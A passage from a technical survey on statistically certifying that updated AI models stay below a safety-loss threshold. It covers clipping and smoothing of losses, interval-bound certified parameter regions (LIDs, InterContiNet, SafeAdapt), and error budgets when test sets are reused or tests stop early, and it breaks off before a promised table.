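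The Bahadur–Savage theorem still applies to these methods. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) explains that a moment bound must be known in advance, and that the interval must become unboundedly wide if σ may be arbitrarily large. A known bound on a moment of order p between 1 and 2 is enough, even without a variance bound, but the interval then shrinks more slowly, roughly as N^(−(p−1)/p). For p = 1.5 this is N^(−1/3), so halving the width takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times under a variance bound.

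### Limiting the model's outputs

For cross-entropy, the developer can change the model so that the loss itself has a limit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) calls this prediction smoothing. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Prediction smoothing mixes these probabilities with a small uniform probability:

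p̃ = (1 − α)p + α/W

where W is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and α is the mixing weight. Every token now has a probability of at least α/W, so the cross-entropy is never more than ln(W/α). The paper uses this to bound a model's loss on new text from its results on training text, but the limit works equally well in a held-out test.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), which uses the same method, gives the exact width of the range. In natural logarithms it is

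ln(1 + (1 − α)W/α)

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.01, the range is about 15.4 wide. The change raises the loss on any token by at most −ln(1 − α), or about 0.01, because p̃ is at least (1 − α)p. Tokens within one document aren't independent, so the developer should average the loss over each document and treat the N documents as the examples.

With 1,000 documents, Hoeffding's margin is 0.60. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 36,000 documents. The range is wide compared with the usual variation between documents, so the empirical Bernstein bound is often a better choice. If the smoothed loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the 1,000 documents, the Bernstein margin is about 0.18.

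A larger α narrows the range but raises the average loss. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) finds a good compromise analytically. If the bound adds C times the worst-case loss to the observed average, the best α is about C/(1 + C). Some α then keeps the smoothed model's observed loss plus this addition at or below

observed loss of the original model + C ln W + √(2C)

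In Hoeffding's bound, C equals h, which depends only on N and β, so the developer can choose α before the test. With 1,000 documents, the formula gives α ≈ 0.037. The margin and the extra loss then add up to about 0.58, compared with 0.61 at α = 0.01, so the exact choice of α matters little.

Unlike clipping, smoothing lets the developer certify the true expected cross-entropy, but only for the smoothed model. The original model might give the correct token a probability of zero, which makes its cross-entropy infinite, so the developer has to deploy the smoothed model for the certificate to apply. This does almost no harm to a classifier that reports probabilities. But at α = 0.01, a chat model that samples from p̃ would pick a token uniformly at random about once in 100 tokens, which would spoil most long replies. At α = 10⁻⁶ this happens about once in a million tokens, and the range of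 the loss widens only from 15.4 to 24.6. Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 documents rises to 0.95.

### Truncation in off-policy evaluation

In reinforcement learning, a cap can make an estimate conservative. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues used high-confidence off-policy evaluation to reweight data from an old policy. The method multiplies each recorded return, the total reward from one run, by a weight. The weight is the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. It can be enormous. For example, if each of ten recorded actions has probability 0.9 under the new policy and 0.1 under the old one, the weight is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

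The test uses a lower confidence bound on the expected return. If returns are never negative, truncating the weighted returns at a cap can only lower their mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. The only error truncation can add is rejecting a good policy. The same cap would be dangerous if the recorded quantity were harm and the developer wanted an upper bound, because an upper bound on the truncated mean could fall below the true mean.

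This asymmetry exists even without truncation. Zhu and Duchi show that a nonnegative quantity with no upper limit has valid and informative lower bounds on its mean, without any assumption about its variance. A developer using an unbounded nonnegative loss can therefore sometimes prove that a model is unsafe, but can never usefully certify that it is safe.

Zhu and Duchi's methods also apply to clipped losses, because U − φ is never negative once the loss is capped at U. A lower bound on the mean of U − φ gives an upper bound on the mean of the clipped loss, even if the loss has no floor. In the betting game described earlier, the gambler had to choose each stake before seeing the result. They prove that in a test of fixed size, the developer may instead use the constant stake that turns out best in hindsight and still certify the update if the wealth reaches 1/β, as Wang and Zhao conjectured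 in 2003. Zhu and Duchi also extend the Clopper–Pearson test from yes/no outcomes to any nonnegative quantity. In their simulations, the extended test had substantially more power than the earlier betting and empirical Bernstein methods.

### Choosing the cap

The developer must choose U without looking at the test losses. Setting U to the largest observed test loss would undo the protection. In the counterexample, a test of 1,000 examples contains no large losses 37% of the time. The cap, the clipped average and the margin would then all be 0, and the developer would certify the model at any positive threshold. The developer can use the candidate set to learn about typical losses, because it is separate from the test set. To try several caps on the test set, the developer can list them in advance and divide β among them.

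The cap U must also be above the threshold δ. Otherwise the clipped mean can't exceed δ, and the certificate holds for every model. A cap only slightly above δ is nearly as uninformative, because a model fails only if almost every loss reaches the cap.

Within these limits, the right cap depends on what the threshold is meant to protect. Sometimes losses above a certain point are equally bad in practice. A model will almost never produce the correct answer, whether it gives that answer a probability of e^(−10) or e^(−20). If the developer only cares whether the model answers correctly, a cap of 10 removes a difference that doesn't matter. The clipped loss is then arguably the better measure of safety, and its certificate needs no correction.

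Money is different because a $100,000 loss is a thousand times worse than a $100 loss. The purchasing model described earlier wastes about $1 on most purchases but $100,000 on one in 10,000. If each loss is capped at $10, the model's expected clipped loss is about $1. The developer could then use a few hundred purchases to certify the model at a $2 threshold, even though the company would lose about $11 per purchase on average.

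It would be better here to limit the loss itself, as prediction smoothing does for cross-entropy. If the model needed a person's approval for any purchase over $500, no unsupervised mistake could cost more than $500, and the expected loss would fall to about $1.05. If the developer then tested the model on about 4,400 purchases and found an average loss of $1, a standard deviation of $0.50 and no costly mistakes, the empirical Bernstein bound would certify that the expected loss is at most $2.

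When no such limit is possible, the developer can certify both the clipped mean and the rate at which losses exceed the cap, using half of β for each. In the counterexample with a cap of 10, about 3,700 examples with no loss above 10 would show that such losses occur at most once in 1,000. A developer who needs a lower rate can set a stricter limit, which requires a larger test. The two certificates still don't limit the expected loss, but they do limit how often losses exceed the cap, and people who know how much harm a failure could do can judge whether that rate is acceptable.

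## Certifying a whole region of parameters before any update

The tests described so far certify one finished model, so a developer who changes the model again has to test it again. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify first and update later. They look for a region of parameter values in which every model meets the safety threshold, and then keep all later updates inside it. They call such a region a locally invariant domain (LID). It is a connected set T that contains the current parameters θ and satisfies

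for every θ′ in T: E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

Any update mechanism that only returns parameters in T is δ-safe, whatever data it receives.

The researchers look for the largest T they can find, because a larger region leaves more models available to later training. Searching over regions of every shape is intractable, so they search for a box, which gives each parameter an interval of allowed values.

Once the box exists, anyone can check whether a later model lies inside it by comparing the model's parameters with the box's bounds, without running the model. The researchers suggest that a company could use this to let customers fine-tune its model while ensuring in advance that the fine-tuned model keeps the original alignment.

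### Interval bound propagation on a small network

A box contains infinitely many models, so the developer can't run them all. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead handles the whole box at once. For each value the network computes, it finds an interval that contains that value for every model in the box.

Take a tiny network that decides whether to refuse a request. Its input x is a single number that measures how suspicious the request looks. It computes

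h = max(0, w × x)

score = v × h + b

and refuses if the score is positive. Let w = 1, v = 3 and b = −4. For a harmful request with x = 2, h is 2 and the score is 2, so the network refuses and the safety loss is 0.

Now let each parameter vary by up to 0.1 in either direction:

1. w lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so w × x lies between 1.8 and 2.2.
2. The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, never decreases, so applying it to both ends gives the interval for h, again 1.8 to 2.2.
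3. v lies between 2.9 and 3.1, so v × h lies between 2.9 × 1.8 = 5.22 and 3.1 × 2.2 = 6.82.
4. b lies between −4.1 and −3.9, so the score lies between 1.12 and 2.92.

Every model in the box refuses this request. When some of the numbers are negative, the smallest product may come from a pair other than the two lower endpoints, so interval bound propagation (IBP) computes all four products of endpoints and takes the smallest and the largest.

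A less obvious harmful request has x = 1.6. The original network gives it a score of 0.8, and the lowest score in the box is 0.076, so every model in the box still refuses it. If the parameters may vary by 0.2, the lowest score falls to 0.28 for the first request and −0.616 for the second. The worst-case loss is then 0 on the first request and 1 on the second, so the average is 0.5.

A classifier with several classes computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. For the worst case, IBP combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for the others. If the correct class still has the highest score, every model in the box classifies the example correctly.

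Real networks multiply large matrices, and checking four products for each pair of entries would be slow. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a faster rule that describes each interval by its midpoint and radius. The whole calculation takes at most about four times as much compute as running one model. The rule can make intervals slightly wider than necessary, as in step 3, where it gives 5.18 to 6.82 instead of 5.22 to 6.82.

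### The search for a large box

Letting every parameter vary by the same amount makes the certified region smaller than it needs to be. For the request with x = 2, all three parameters of the small network can vary by about 0.234 before the lowest score reaches 0. But a change in w affects the score six times as much as an equal change in b. If w can vary by 0.111, v by 0.333 and b by 0.667, the network still refuses everywhere in the box, and the box has nearly twice the volume.

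The search therefore adjusts every interval separately. It solves

maximise the size of T, subject to (1/N) × [φ_T(x₁, y₁) + … + φ_T(x_N, y_N)] ≤ δ

where φ_T(x, y) is IBP's upper bound on the loss that any model in T can have on that example. A primal-dual method turns the constraint into a price, λ, and works with

size of T + λ × (δ − average worst-case loss)

The method alternates between two steps. One adjusts the ends of the intervals to increase this total. The other raises λ if the average worst-case loss is above δ and lowers it, though never below 0, if the loss is below δ. The box shrinks when λ is high and can grow when it is low.

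The search needs gradients, but accuracy has no useful ones because it changes in jumps. During the search, the researchers replace accuracy with soft accuracy, the average probability the model gives to the correct class. The search can also end on a box that slightly violates the constraint, so they recompute the worst case afterwards with the real accuracy.

A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task had appeared early. The researchers think the search increasingly widens intervals for parameters that have little effect on the output, so they stop the search early and save several boxes along the way.

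### Projection and intersection

Later training can use any method, as long as it ends inside the box. Projection ensures this by moving each parameter that has left its interval to the nearest end of that interval. Suppose the small network's box lets each parameter vary by up to 0.1, and fine-tuning proposes w = 1.3, v = 2.95 and b = −4.05. Projection changes w to 1.1 and leaves the other two alone. The researchers project after every training step so training can look for the best model within the box.

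The acceptance test in earlier sections rejects an unsafe update and keeps the old model, whereas projection always returns a safe model if T is a true LID. But the projected model may not have learned the new task, because the box may contain no model that does it well.

When a model learns several tasks in turn, each new task gets its own region, and later updates must stay in the intersection of all of them. The intersection of two boxes is also a box. For each parameter, its lower end is the higher of the two lower ends, and its upper end is the lower of the two upper ends. Because the intersection lies inside every earlier region, the earlier certificates still apply without any old data. Other ways of combining regions do not have this property. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026), which aggregates certified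 regions from separately trained models, has to verify each combined region again.

An intersection can only shrink as tasks accumulate, so the model gradually loses its ability to learn. The developer also has to divide the allowed error among the tasks. With five tasks and a total β of 0.05, each certificate gets 0.01, which makes Hoeffding's margin 24% wider.

### One test for every later update

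A LID has to be safe in terms of the true expected loss, but the search for one uses a finite sample. To account for the difference, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues derive margins from Chebyshev's and Hoeffding's inequalities. They apply these margins to the average loss of one updated model, which isn't enough to guarantee that all future updates are safe.

If a fixed model θ′ is unsafe, a random sample makes it look safe with probability at most β. But different unsafe models look safe on different samples, and a box holds infinitely many models, so a large box may contain an unsafe model that looks safe on whatever sample the developer draws. A later update could easily produce such a model, for instance if a customer's fine-tuning data include the test prompts.

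The developer can solve this by testing the region instead of a model. The steps are:

1. Fix T, using any data except the test set.
2. Draw N fresh examples from the distribution on which the model must stay safe.
3. Compute φ_T for each example and take the average, φ̂_T.
4. Certify T if φ̂_T plus the margin is at most δ.

Because T is fixed in advance, the N worst-case losses are independent draws from one distribution. If they lie between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality applies to them as it does to ordinary losses. With probability at least 1 − β,

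E[φ_T(x, y)] ≤ φ̂_T + (b − a)√(ln(1/β)/(2N))

No model in T can have a higher loss on any example than φ_T, so for every θ′ in T

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ E[φ_T(x, y)]

This second inequality is deterministic, so the guarantee can fail only if the estimate of a single number, E[φ_T], is wrong. One test therefore covers every model in T, no matter how many updates follow or how someone chooses them, even if those updates train on the test examples. The developer needs a new test only to certify a new region.

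Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, take the same statistical step for a different purpose, to bound how much a model's results on its training data overstate its results on new data. They fix regions of parameters before looking at an independent validation set, compute how much the loss on each example can vary across each region, and apply the empirical Bernstein bound to these values.

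### The price of covering every model

The worst-case loss, averaged over prompts, can be much higher than the average loss of the worst model. Suppose a region contained 50 models, each of which gave harmful replies to a different 2% of prompts. Every model would be well below a 5% threshold. But every prompt would have one model that failed on it, so the worst-case loss would always be 1 and the region could never pass. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the region contains an unsafe model.

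Suppose IBP could be applied to the chat model in the running example, which gave 20 harmful replies to 1,000 prompts. The worst-case loss on each prompt is 0 or 1, so the developer can use the exact Clopper–Pearson bound. At δ = β = 0.05, the region passes if at most 38 prompts could draw a harmful reply from some model in it. The current model fails on 20, so at most 18 more prompts can be added to that count. Hoeffding's inequality allows only 11 prompts, so no region around this model could pass. With 5,000 prompts, Hoeffding's limit rises to 163, and the current model would fail on about 100 prompts, so about 63 more could be added.

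### When the search and the test share examples

The proof fails if the search has used the test examples. For example, a model might have a separate parameter for each of 10,000 equally common kinds of harmful request, which decides whether it refuses that kind. The current model refuses all of them. A sample of 1,000 requests contains at most 1,000 kinds, so at least 9,000 parameters have no effect on its responses to the sample. A search that maximises the size of the box will extend the box as far as it can along these parameters, because doing so doesn't change the results on the sample.

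The worst-case loss on the sample is then 0. But the box contains a model in which all 9,000 parameters have the wrong value, and this model fails on at least 90% of requests. Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 examples is 0.039, which is too small to help. On 1,000 fresh requests, the average worst-case loss would be around 0.9 or higher, so the region would fail certification.

The failure in this example comes from adjusting thousands of intervals separately. The developer can safely reuse the test data to adjust a single number. Suppose the developer sets the shape of the box using other data and, if the region fails, shrinks it towards θ by one common factor until it passes with the margin included. The worst-case loss on each example can only rise as the box grows. The final box can therefore have an expected worst-case loss above δ only if the average worst-case loss on the test data is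 misleadingly low at the size where the expected loss first exceeds δ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that to β, so the developer doesn't need a new test set.

Choosing among several saved boxes requires more caution, because they may differ in shape. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran 700 steps in their language experiments and saved a box every 20 steps, for a total of 35. Giving each box an error allowance of β/35 would widen Hoeffding's margin by 48%.

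### What the paper's text and algorithm show

The text of *Provably Safe Model Updates* describes an evaluation set that the developer holds out during training, but the printed algorithm for a series of tasks doesn't show one. For each task, the algorithm draws a dataset, trains the model on it, and passes the same dataset to the routine that computes the region. The routine might set some examples aside, but the algorithm doesn't include such a step.

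The text and the formulas also treat the margin differently. In the text, the observed average must be at most δ minus the margin. The optimisation problem requires only that the average be at most δ, and the formula for the final check also omits the margin. The tables of experimental settings list neither β nor the number of held-out examples for certification.

On the printed evidence, the certified accuracies in the experiments are worst cases over the region for a particular set of examples, and have not been shown to hold for the whole distribution with a stated β. The developer can get such a guarantee by testing the finished region on fresh data and allowing a margin for sampling error. The margin would matter most in a variant that stores old examples and recomputes the region from 200 of them per task, where Hoeffding's margin at β = 0.05 is 0.087.

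### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of keeping updates in a certified box, with a method called InterContiNet. The method first trains the interval midpoints in the ordinary way. It then starts from the widest intervals that fit inside the previous task's box and shrinks them until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the model's accuracy. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticise the method for seeking any box that meets the target rather than a large one.

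The guaranteed accuracy can be far below the model's actual accuracy. On pictures of clothing, InterContiNet reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. With the fraction set to 95%, it guaranteed that this accuracy would never fall below about 90.5%. With the fraction set to 5%, the guarantee was under 5%, but the model kept more than 90% accuracy throughout the experiment.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the researchers used a fraction of 10%. A worst-case accuracy of 10% is useless for a two-class task, where guessing gives 50%. After five such tasks, the method's average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 64.7% for ordinary training and 93.0% for Learning without Forgetting, a method that gives no guarantees.

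Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they compute the guarantees on the training set, so the guarantees may not hold on test data that differs from it. Their method has no finite-sample correction. It also excludes batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales values using running statistics, because nobody can know in advance how those statistics will change.

### Experiments with locally invariant domains

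Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their LID method on Split-MNIST, which divides handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. When the model was given the pair of digits to choose between, every method stayed accurate on earlier tasks. When the model had to choose among all the digits seen so far, accuracy fell for every method, but LID was competitive and also gave a lower bound on accuracy. InterContiNet's boxes often collapsed, leaving little room to learn.

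On Split-CIFAR10, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 image network on the first task, then changed only the classifier on top of it. In the version where the model always separates animals from vehicles but is given new kinds of each, the LID method had higher observed accuracy than the competing methods. Its certified accuracy was lower than their observed accuracy. Certified accuracy can be lower because it has to hold for the worst model in the box, whereas observed accuracy describes only the model that training produced.

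The language experiments used embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. The researchers kept five embedding models frozen and trained only a linear layer to detect hate speech in the Jigsaw dataset. They computed a box for this layer, then fine-tuned the layer within the box on five other hate-speech datasets. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than without the constraint and sometimes matched or exceeded a baseline. The certified accuracy on Jigsaw was below the observed accuracy but often substantial. Results were comparable in a similar experiment that adapted an English sentiment classifier to other languages.

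In both language experiments, the certificate is for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. A classifier can't score well on this measure by always choosing the most common class, but each example from a rare class counts for more, which changes the margin of error. The simplest valid approach is to bound the error on each class separately. With 900 harmless and 100 hateful comments, and β = 0.05 split equally between the classes, Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 0.045 and 0.136. The margin for balanced accuracy is their average, 0.091, compared with 0.039 for ordinary accuracy on the same 1,000 comments. Applying the inequality once to the weighted average, with the class sizes held fixed, reduces the margin for balanced accuracy to 0.065.

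Knowing something about the next task helps a lot in choosing the region. On Split-MNIST, an ordinary LID left so little useful room that the model reached only 0.20 accuracy on the second task. The researchers used a small sample from that task to estimate which parameters mattered for it, and froze most of the others. With 82.5% of the parameters frozen, accuracy rose to an average of 0.73 over 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18. Freezing 95% left too few parameters free, and accuracy dropped to 0.07 or less. When they chose the frozen parameters using only the first task, the best accuracy was 0.39. Using data from the next task doesn't weaken the guarantee, provided the final test of the region uses fresh examples from the old task.

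The method is fast enough to be practical for small networks. Training on two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet. The researchers attribute most of the 27 extra seconds to computing the LID, but by their own figures this took 13 seconds, slightly less than half.

### SafeAdapt's deterministic guarantee

A developer who can list every case that matters does not need a sample. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) lists every such case for reinforcement learning in small simulated worlds. The method needs a rule specifying which actions are unsafe in each state. It lists every state with at least one unsafe action, then searches for a box of parameters in which every policy chooses a safe action in all of those states. Later training projects each update onto this box.

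The search needs a smooth measure of safety, so it uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has m safe actions, the policy's most likely action is certain to be safe whenever

total probability of safe actions > m/(1 + m)

At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(1 + m), and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With two safe actions, for example, a combined probability above 2/3 is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may exclude some safe policies.

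The guarantee has no β because the list contains every safety-critical state. The guarantee requires a finite number of states, a correct rule for unsafe actions, at least one safe action in every critical state, and a safe starting policy. The policy must always take its most likely action rather than choose at random.

The researchers compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. In the game Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, and the holes are in different places in the new task. The table shows averages over repeated runs after training on the new task.

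| Grid | Method | Critical states handled safely, old task | Safe journeys, old task | Success on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | Unrestricted | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

Mistakes in a few states can make most journeys unsafe. After unrestricted training on the 4 × 4 grid, the agent was safe in 88% of critical states, but only 10% of its journeys on the old task avoided the holes.

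SafeAdapt preserves safety on the old task but not performance. In a second game, the agent had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. Its average reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91 after the update, the same as with unrestricted training, even though it never chose an unsafe action.

### Depth and large language models

Interval bounds widen as a network gets deeper. Part of this widening is real, because small changes to many layers can compound. If each layer multiplies its input by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, an input of 1 can become anything from 0.35 to 2.6 after 10 layers, and from 0.005 to 117 after 50.

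IBP adds a further error because it doesn't track how values depend on each other. Suppose a first-layer value h lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two later units copy it, and the output is the difference between the copies. The output is always 0, but IBP bounds each copy separately, as if one could be 0.9 while the other is 1.1, so it gives an interval from −0.2 to 0.2. Later layers then widen this interval.

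A change in an early layer passes through every later one, so early parameters use up most of the room the threshold allows. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks this can effectively freeze the early layers, so that only the last ones can learn. Methods such as CROWN give tighter bounds than IBP, but Anisimov and colleagues note that they require more computation.

For a single linear layer on top of a frozen network, IBP's worst case for each example is exact. The layer's inputs are known exactly, and each class has its own weights, so one model in the box can produce both the lowest score for the correct class and the highest scores for the others. The certificate is still conservative, because different examples can have different worst models.

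This explains why the language experiments certify only small classifiers. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker do the same with newer models, training classification heads on top of Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They also find that their bounds get looser with depth. A certified head could filter a chat model's output, but its certificate would cover the filter's accuracy, not the chat model's behaviour.

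A region for the chat model itself would have to cover dozens of layers and whole replies, in which each generated word becomes part of the input for the next. None of these papers attempts this, so a developer who fine-tunes all the layers of a chat model still has to test each finished update.

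## Many updates and a reused test set

When a developer tests each finished update separately, every test adds another chance of a false certificate. To be 95% confident in the whole series, the developer must make each test stricter. How much stricter depends on whether the developer uses fresh prompts for each test or reuses the same ones.

### Fresh prompts for every update

Suppose a developer tests K updates, each on new prompts at β = 0.05. If every update is just over the threshold, each passes with probability close to 5%, and the chance that at least one of them passes is about

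1 − 0.95^K

This is 40% for 10 updates, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100.

The developer can fix this by dividing β among the tests, as with several candidates for one update. If each of the K tests has an error probability of at most β/K, the total is at most β (the union bound), so with probability at least 1 − β no unsafe update in the series passes. Updates may depend on earlier results, provided the developer finalizes each one before drawing its test prompts.

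For K = 100, β/K is 0.0005, and Hoeffding's margin grows by a factor of

√(ln(K/β)/ln(1/β)) = √(7.60/3.00) ≈ 1.6

With 1,000 prompts, the margin rises from 0.039 to 0.062, which is larger than δ = 0.05, so no model could pass. The exact bound for yes/no losses is affected much less. Its limit falls from 38 harmful replies to 28, so the running example, with 20, still passes. The main drawback is the amount of data needed, since 100 tests of 1,000 prompts each use 100,000 prompts.

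### Reusing one test set

If the developer fixes all K updates before seeing any results, they can test every update on the same 1,000 prompts at β/K each, because the union bound doesn't require the tests to be independent. The guarantee can fail if the developer uses one test's result to design the next update.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger of reusing a held-out set in *The reusable holdout* (*Science*, 2015). They generated data with 10,000 attributes and random labels, so no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. A simulated analyst built a classifier from the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training set and the held-out set. It scored about 63% on the held-out set.

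A developer can still reuse a test set by limiting what each test reveals. Suppose the developer learns only whether each update passed. The first update cannot depend on the test set at all. The second is one of at most two models, depending on whether the first passed or failed, and the third is one of at most four. The number of models that could ever come up in K tests is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(K−1) = 2^K − 1

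In principle, the developer could write down all these models before drawing the test set, with any random choices in training fixed in advance. Each model on the list gets an error allowance of β/2^K. By the union bound, the chance that any unsafe model on the list looks safe is then below β, and the series can only produce models from the list. Hoeffding's margin becomes

ε = (b − a)√(ln(2^K/β)/(2N))

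For K = 100 and β = 0.05, this is 4.9 times the margin for a single test, or 0.19 with 1,000 prompts.

Reusing one test set still takes fewer prompts than drawing fresh data for each update. For models with an observed harm rate of 2% and a threshold of 5%, by the kl inequality, one reused set of about 6,000 prompts is enough for 100 updates that depend on earlier results. Fresh tests at β/K need about 630 prompts each, or 63,000 in all. Each pass/fail answer adds only ln 2, about 0.69, to the logarithm in the margin, whereas each fresh test needs enough prompts to cover the full ln(K/β) = 7.6.

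The saving disappears if the developer learns more than pass or fail. A count of harmful replies among 1,000 prompts has 1,001 possible values, so 100 tests can produce 1,001¹⁰⁰ different histories of results, and Hoeffding's margin is 15 times the single-test margin. The developer learns even more by reading the failed prompts.

Renggli and colleagues built these calculations into ease.ml/ci, a 2019 tool that tests each new version of a model automatically, as software companies do with new code. The developer specifies a condition to test, a tolerance, a confidence level and the number of versions, and the tool calculates how many labelled examples are needed. It allows each test an error probability of β/K if it hides the results from the developer, and β/2^K if it reveals them. For a tolerance of 0.01, β = 0.0001 and 32 versions, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 63,000 examples if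 the results are hidden and 157,000 if they are revealed.

In a third mode, the developer sees the results but retires the test set as soon as a version passes. Until then, the only possible history is a run of failures, so β/K is again enough. The developer can also wait until a later pass to retire the set. Retiring it at the fifth pass, with at most 100 tests, leaves about 79 million possible models instead of 2¹⁰⁰, and the margin is 2.7 times the single-test margin.

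Dwork and colleagues proposed a different remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout that answers the analyst's questions without giving direct access to the held-out set. For each question, it makes a noisy comparison of the training average and the held-out average. When the two nearly agree, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. When they differ, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. In the experiment with random labels, this kept the estimated accuracy near 50%. The analyst can ask a very large number of questions, as long as few of them expose overfitting.

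A developer can also narrow the claim to cover only the average over a fixed pool of examples. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, test updates that a learning system proposes to itself, and they draw a new random sample from the same pool for each test. If the sample is drawn after the candidate is final, the draws are independent of everything the developer has learned, even if some examples have appeared before. The ordinary bounds therefore apply without the factor of 2^K. But the certificate doesn't rule out a model that has memorised the pool's answers.

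### No worse than the last version

A model can become much less safe over many updates even when every certificate is true. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 2%, and the developer accepts any update that is at most one percentage point worse than the previous version. After 20 updates, the harm rate could be 22%. If the developer instead uses a fixed threshold of 5%, a true certificate means the model's harm rate is at most 5%, however many updates came before.

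Statisticians call a test that tolerates a small loss a noninferiority test. Drug regulators have long used such tests to compare a new drug with an existing one. They use the term bio-creep for the gradual decline that occurs when each new drug is slightly worse than the last and becomes the standard for the next. Developers like these tests because many useful updates leave safety unchanged, and a test for strict improvement would reject most of them.

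In a 2021 *Biometrics* paper, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied bio-creep in medical software by simulating rules for approving a series of modifications to a prediction algorithm. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple rules with no guarantee on the error rate. They also designed two rules that compare each modification with previously approved versions, one limiting the number of bad approvals and the other limiting their share. Both controlled bad approvals in the simulations without blocking many good modifications. These results assume that the patient population doesn't change.

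The US Food and Drug Administration now lets manufacturers plan a series of updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, states the acceptance criteria, and assesses the modifications' impact. The impact assessment compares each modified version with the device before any of the planned changes and considers the changes' cumulative effect. This addresses bio-creep because the reference point does not move with each update.

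Pu and colleagues' grading system accepts an edit only if it spoils at most 8% of the latest version's correct decisions. They draw fresh answers for each round, but say that their guarantee covers one edit and that a series would require dividing the error further. The losses can also compound. If ten edits each spoiled 8% of the remaining correct decisions of some kind, and none restored any, only 43% of the original correct decisions of that kind would still be correct.

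### Stopping a test early

The bounds in earlier sections hold at a sample size fixed in advance. A developer who checks the result after every hundred prompts and stops at the first pass has many chances to pass by luck, so the error rate can rise well above β. The betting test described earlier avoids this problem.

If the model is unsafe, the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1. Now suppose that the gambler stops playing as soon as the wealth reaches 1/β, the level at which the developer certifies the update. Stopping cannot make an unfavourable game favourable, so the expected wealth at that moment is still at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of having reached 1/β is at most β. This result, Ville's inequality, covers the whole course of the test:

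Pr(the wealth ever reaches 1/β) ≤ β

The wealth is an e-value, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the model is unsafe. An e-process is a sequence of e-values that remains valid no matter when the developer stops.

With early stopping, the developer may not have to run all 1,000 prompts. With δ = 0.05, β = 0.05 and a constant stake of 0.5, a model that gives only harmless replies passes after 122 prompts, and a model with a true harm rate of 2% needs about 270 on average.

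A confidence sequence does the same for a confidence interval: with probability at least 1 − β, it contains the true mean at every sample size at once. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses a version with the margin

(1/n) × √((ρ + nσ²) × (2 ln(2/β) + ln((ρ + nσ²)/ρ)))

where n is the number of examples so far and ρ is a constant, fixed in advance, that decides where the margin is tightest. For losses between 0 and 1, σ is 0.5. With ρ = 30 and β = 0.05, the margin after 1,000 examples is 0.052, compared with 0.039 for Hoeffding's. Part of the difference arises because this version covers errors in both directions.

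Anytime-valid tests correct for repeated looks at one candidate, but testing a series of candidates needs a further correction. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026) simulates 3,000 research programs in which an agent picks about ten candidate trading strategies, none with any real gain. Repeated ordinary tests at the 5% level approved at least one worthless strategy in 93% of the programs. Giving each strategy its own anytime-valid test at 5% reduced this to 18.4%. When the strategies in a program shared a single 5% error budget, the figure was 1.8%.

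### Budgets for a series with no fixed end

Dividing β by K requires a maximum number of tests, which a developer may not know. The alternative is a list of shrinking allowances, β₁, β₂, β₃ and so on, whose total never exceeds β. Wu and colleagues suggest

β_k = β/(k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the sum over the first K tests is β(1 − 1/(K + 1)), which is less than β for every K.

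By the union bound, the chance of even one false certificate in an endless series is then at most β. Each test must be valid given everything that happened before it, but the tests need not be independent. The developer has to reserve the allowance before seeing any results and count failed and interrupted tests too. Restarting the program must not reset k to 1.

The table shows how the budget runs out when every test uses 1,000 fresh prompts and the exact bound, with δ = 0.05 and β = 0.05.

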